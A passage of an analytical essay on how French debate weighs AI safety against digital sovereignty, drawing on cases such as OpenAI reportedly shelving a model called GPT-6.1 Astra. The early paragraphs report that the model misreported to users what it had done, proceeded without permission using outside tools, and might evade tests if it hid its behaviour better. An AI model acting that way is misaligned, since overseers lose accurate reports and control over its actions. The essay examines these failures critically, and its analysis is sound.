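OpenAI's decision to shelve its model GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates how the two arguments lead to different questions about the same event. This example does not come from a Thinkerview interview. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

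Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

A safety researcher would ask why the model failed. Training may have rewarded finished tasks so strongly that the model learned to treat asking for permission as an obstacle, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. The dishonesty is the more serious fault, because a person who supervises an agent through its own reports cannot correct what it leaves out. A researcher would also ask whether the same tests would catch a model that hid its behaviour better. That question is more pressing because OpenAI expects its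 future models to be even more capable, Zeff reports.

Someone concerned with sovereignty would ask who may decide for users in France. OpenAI judged the model by its own standard and made the decision itself. A French company that had planned a product around the October release could only wait. The decision probably protected French users this time, but they would have had no more say if OpenAI had set a lower standard and released the model. Beaumont adds that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A French deputy might reasonably object that it was American executives and an American president who discussed the industry's accountability that week.

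If OpenAI fixed both faults, the safety researcher would be largely satisfied, but French dependence on OpenAI would probably grow because the product would be better. If Mistral built a model with the same faults, France would gain some independence but no safety. A public body that could test models before release and block the bad ones would serve both safety and independence. Karamanli comes close to this idea by asking the government how it will make sure that AI models used in digital defence can be audited and traced.

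### Objections in both directions

Mensch rejects the safety argument. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, he told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter that warnings of extreme risk were mostly "distraction tactics", a phrase used in the headline of *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He called the extreme risks science fiction. In his view, the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and the companies giving the warnings were the ones with the tools to exert it. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) quotes him making a similar complaint two years earlier, when he called the fascination with human-level AI "very religious".

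A warning about superintelligence is not false just because the American executive who gives it may well have a selfish reason to do so. Mensch has interests too, since fear of American suppliers helps sell Mistral's products. The events of September also count against his argument, because a company that only wanted to distract regulators would be unlikely to give up a product launch and pause its most advanced training.

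Mensch's testimony in May even supplied part of the safety argument that people can lose control of AI without any machine rebelling, if supervisors stop thinking. He told deputies that Mistral keeps people "in the loop" for important decisions, but admitted that people are a little lazy and think less as the machine does more. He also said that armies already use AI to make battlefield decisions and that France must not forgo autonomous systems.

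Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, doubts that the technology can go that far. In a November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*, she said that language models had no understanding of the world, could not produce a plan of action and would remain reactive. That prediction has failed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it continued tasks when it should have stopped to ask. Devillers may still be right that such systems do not understand people the way people do, but an agent can do damage without that understanding.

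Devillers's own worries do not depend on the prediction. She says that chatbots repeat users' words back to them, which makes people feel understood and can create emotional dependence. She thinks European legislators were wrong to class chatbots as a moderate risk, and she contrasts their vague wording on manipulation with a more specific Californian law on companion chatbots. She also cites a British study that put 300 questions about Ukraine to several models. By her account, ChatGPT drew on Russian-linked sources or narratives three times as often as the others. Above all, she wants schools to teach how these systems work. The harms she describes affect users today, and a French-made chatbot designed to hold attention could cause them just as easily.

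Safety advocates answer the case for domestic capacity mainly by arguing that a national model can be as badly aligned as a foreign one, and that national competition can push every developer to move faster. The second argument applies more strongly to Mistral the more it succeeds, because a company well behind the leaders puts little pressure on them. Supporters of domestic capacity can answer that a country with no AI industry has little influence over an international agreement on safety. In his interview with HugoDécrypte, Yoshua Bengio tried to hold both positions by proposing that allied democracies build advanced AI together.

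Open models divide the two sides more sharply. Mistral gave away its early models so that anyone could modify and run them, which Mensch describes as a way to decentralise the industry and displace established companies. Releasing models this way reduces dependence, because a supplier cannot switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own machines. For the same reason, a developer could not recall the copies if it later found faults like those in GPT-6.1 Astra.

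### Does the contrast follow language?

Bengio is not the only French speaker to make the safety argument. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent French think tank, works on preventing major risks from AI. CeSIA complains in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, its newsletter about the New Delhi summit, that the word "voluntary" appears 15 times in the final declaration. It wants binding "red lines" and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify them.

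The newsletter is also relevant to Mensch's accusation. Around the time of the summit, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all argued publicly for some form of international oversight, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to distract governments from regulation. But a company risks little by calling for a treaty when the US government "totally" rejects global governance of AI, as a Trump administration official repeated at the time.

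Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has directed its criticism at the French government. It says the commission that advised the government on AI in 2023 and 2024 had a conflict of interest. The commission's members included Mensch and Cédric O, a former digital minister, and its report called for heavy investment in French AI. At an Assemblée nationale hearing in May 2026, the inquiry's chairman said that O had left the government in May 2022, become a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, a month before the commission reported.

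These dates confirm Pause IA's claim that O had a financial interest in the subject. They do not show that this interest changed the commission's advice, since economists with no stake in AI might have given the same advice. A commission on AI needs members who have built it, but their presence is a further reason to include people who study how AI could go badly wrong.

Lê Nguyên Hoang, the mathematician behind the YouTube channel Science4All, connects the two arguments. *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, his 2019 book with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi, sets out the problem of making AI reliably beneficial. He treats the recommendation algorithms of platforms such as YouTube as an urgent case, because they already determine what billions of people see. An algorithm that maximises viewing time against viewers' interests is an alignment failure, and it also gives its owner great influence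 over public debate. Hoang co-founded Tournesol, a platform where users compare videos to help decide which ones it recommends. He therefore treats the choice of an AI system's aims as a democratic question as well as a technical one.

English-speaking scholars often frame the argument in terms of power. *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (Bradford, 2026), a translated article by a Columbia University law professor, argues that AI is giving large companies unprecedented power over states. In *Big Tech's Rise to Political Power*, the American political scientist Allison Stanger told Naudet (2022) that technology had developed faster than the law, leaving a vacuum in governance. Mhalla is now a research fellow at New York University, according to Seven Stories Press' *Asma Mhalla*.

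The contrast therefore has little to do with language and more to do with a country's place in the market. Americans can worry about OpenAI's power over their democracy, but they have no reason to fear that a foreign government will cut off their access to its models. People on both sides of the Atlantic worry about concentration of power, while digital sovereignty mainly concerns countries that import their AI. French institutions also bring the two arguments together. Ifri invited Mensch to debate with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and one of the best-known voices warning about loss of control, at an event called *AI and Systemic Risks*.

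### What the record supports for Thinkerview

The evidence that Thinkerview frames AI distinctively is weak. Laurent Alexandre's writing on Europe's dependence and the channel's early episode titles about surveillance and state power fit the argument about power better than the one about loss of control, but they all date from 2017 or earlier. AI safety was still a specialist subject in English then, and a general interview programme in London or New York might well have covered similar topics.

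The other differences belong to the wider French debate. Mensch's dismissal of extreme risks, Devillers's doubts about language models, Mhalla's account of Big States and the replies from CeSIA and Pause IA all come from other outlets. Sky may also have interviewed any of these people, since the record of interviews is so incomplete, but a guest's opinion would not be the channel's. Sky's questions would be better evidence of Thinkerview's framing, particularly whether he asked a guest like Bengio about the behaviour of AI systems or only about the companies that own them.
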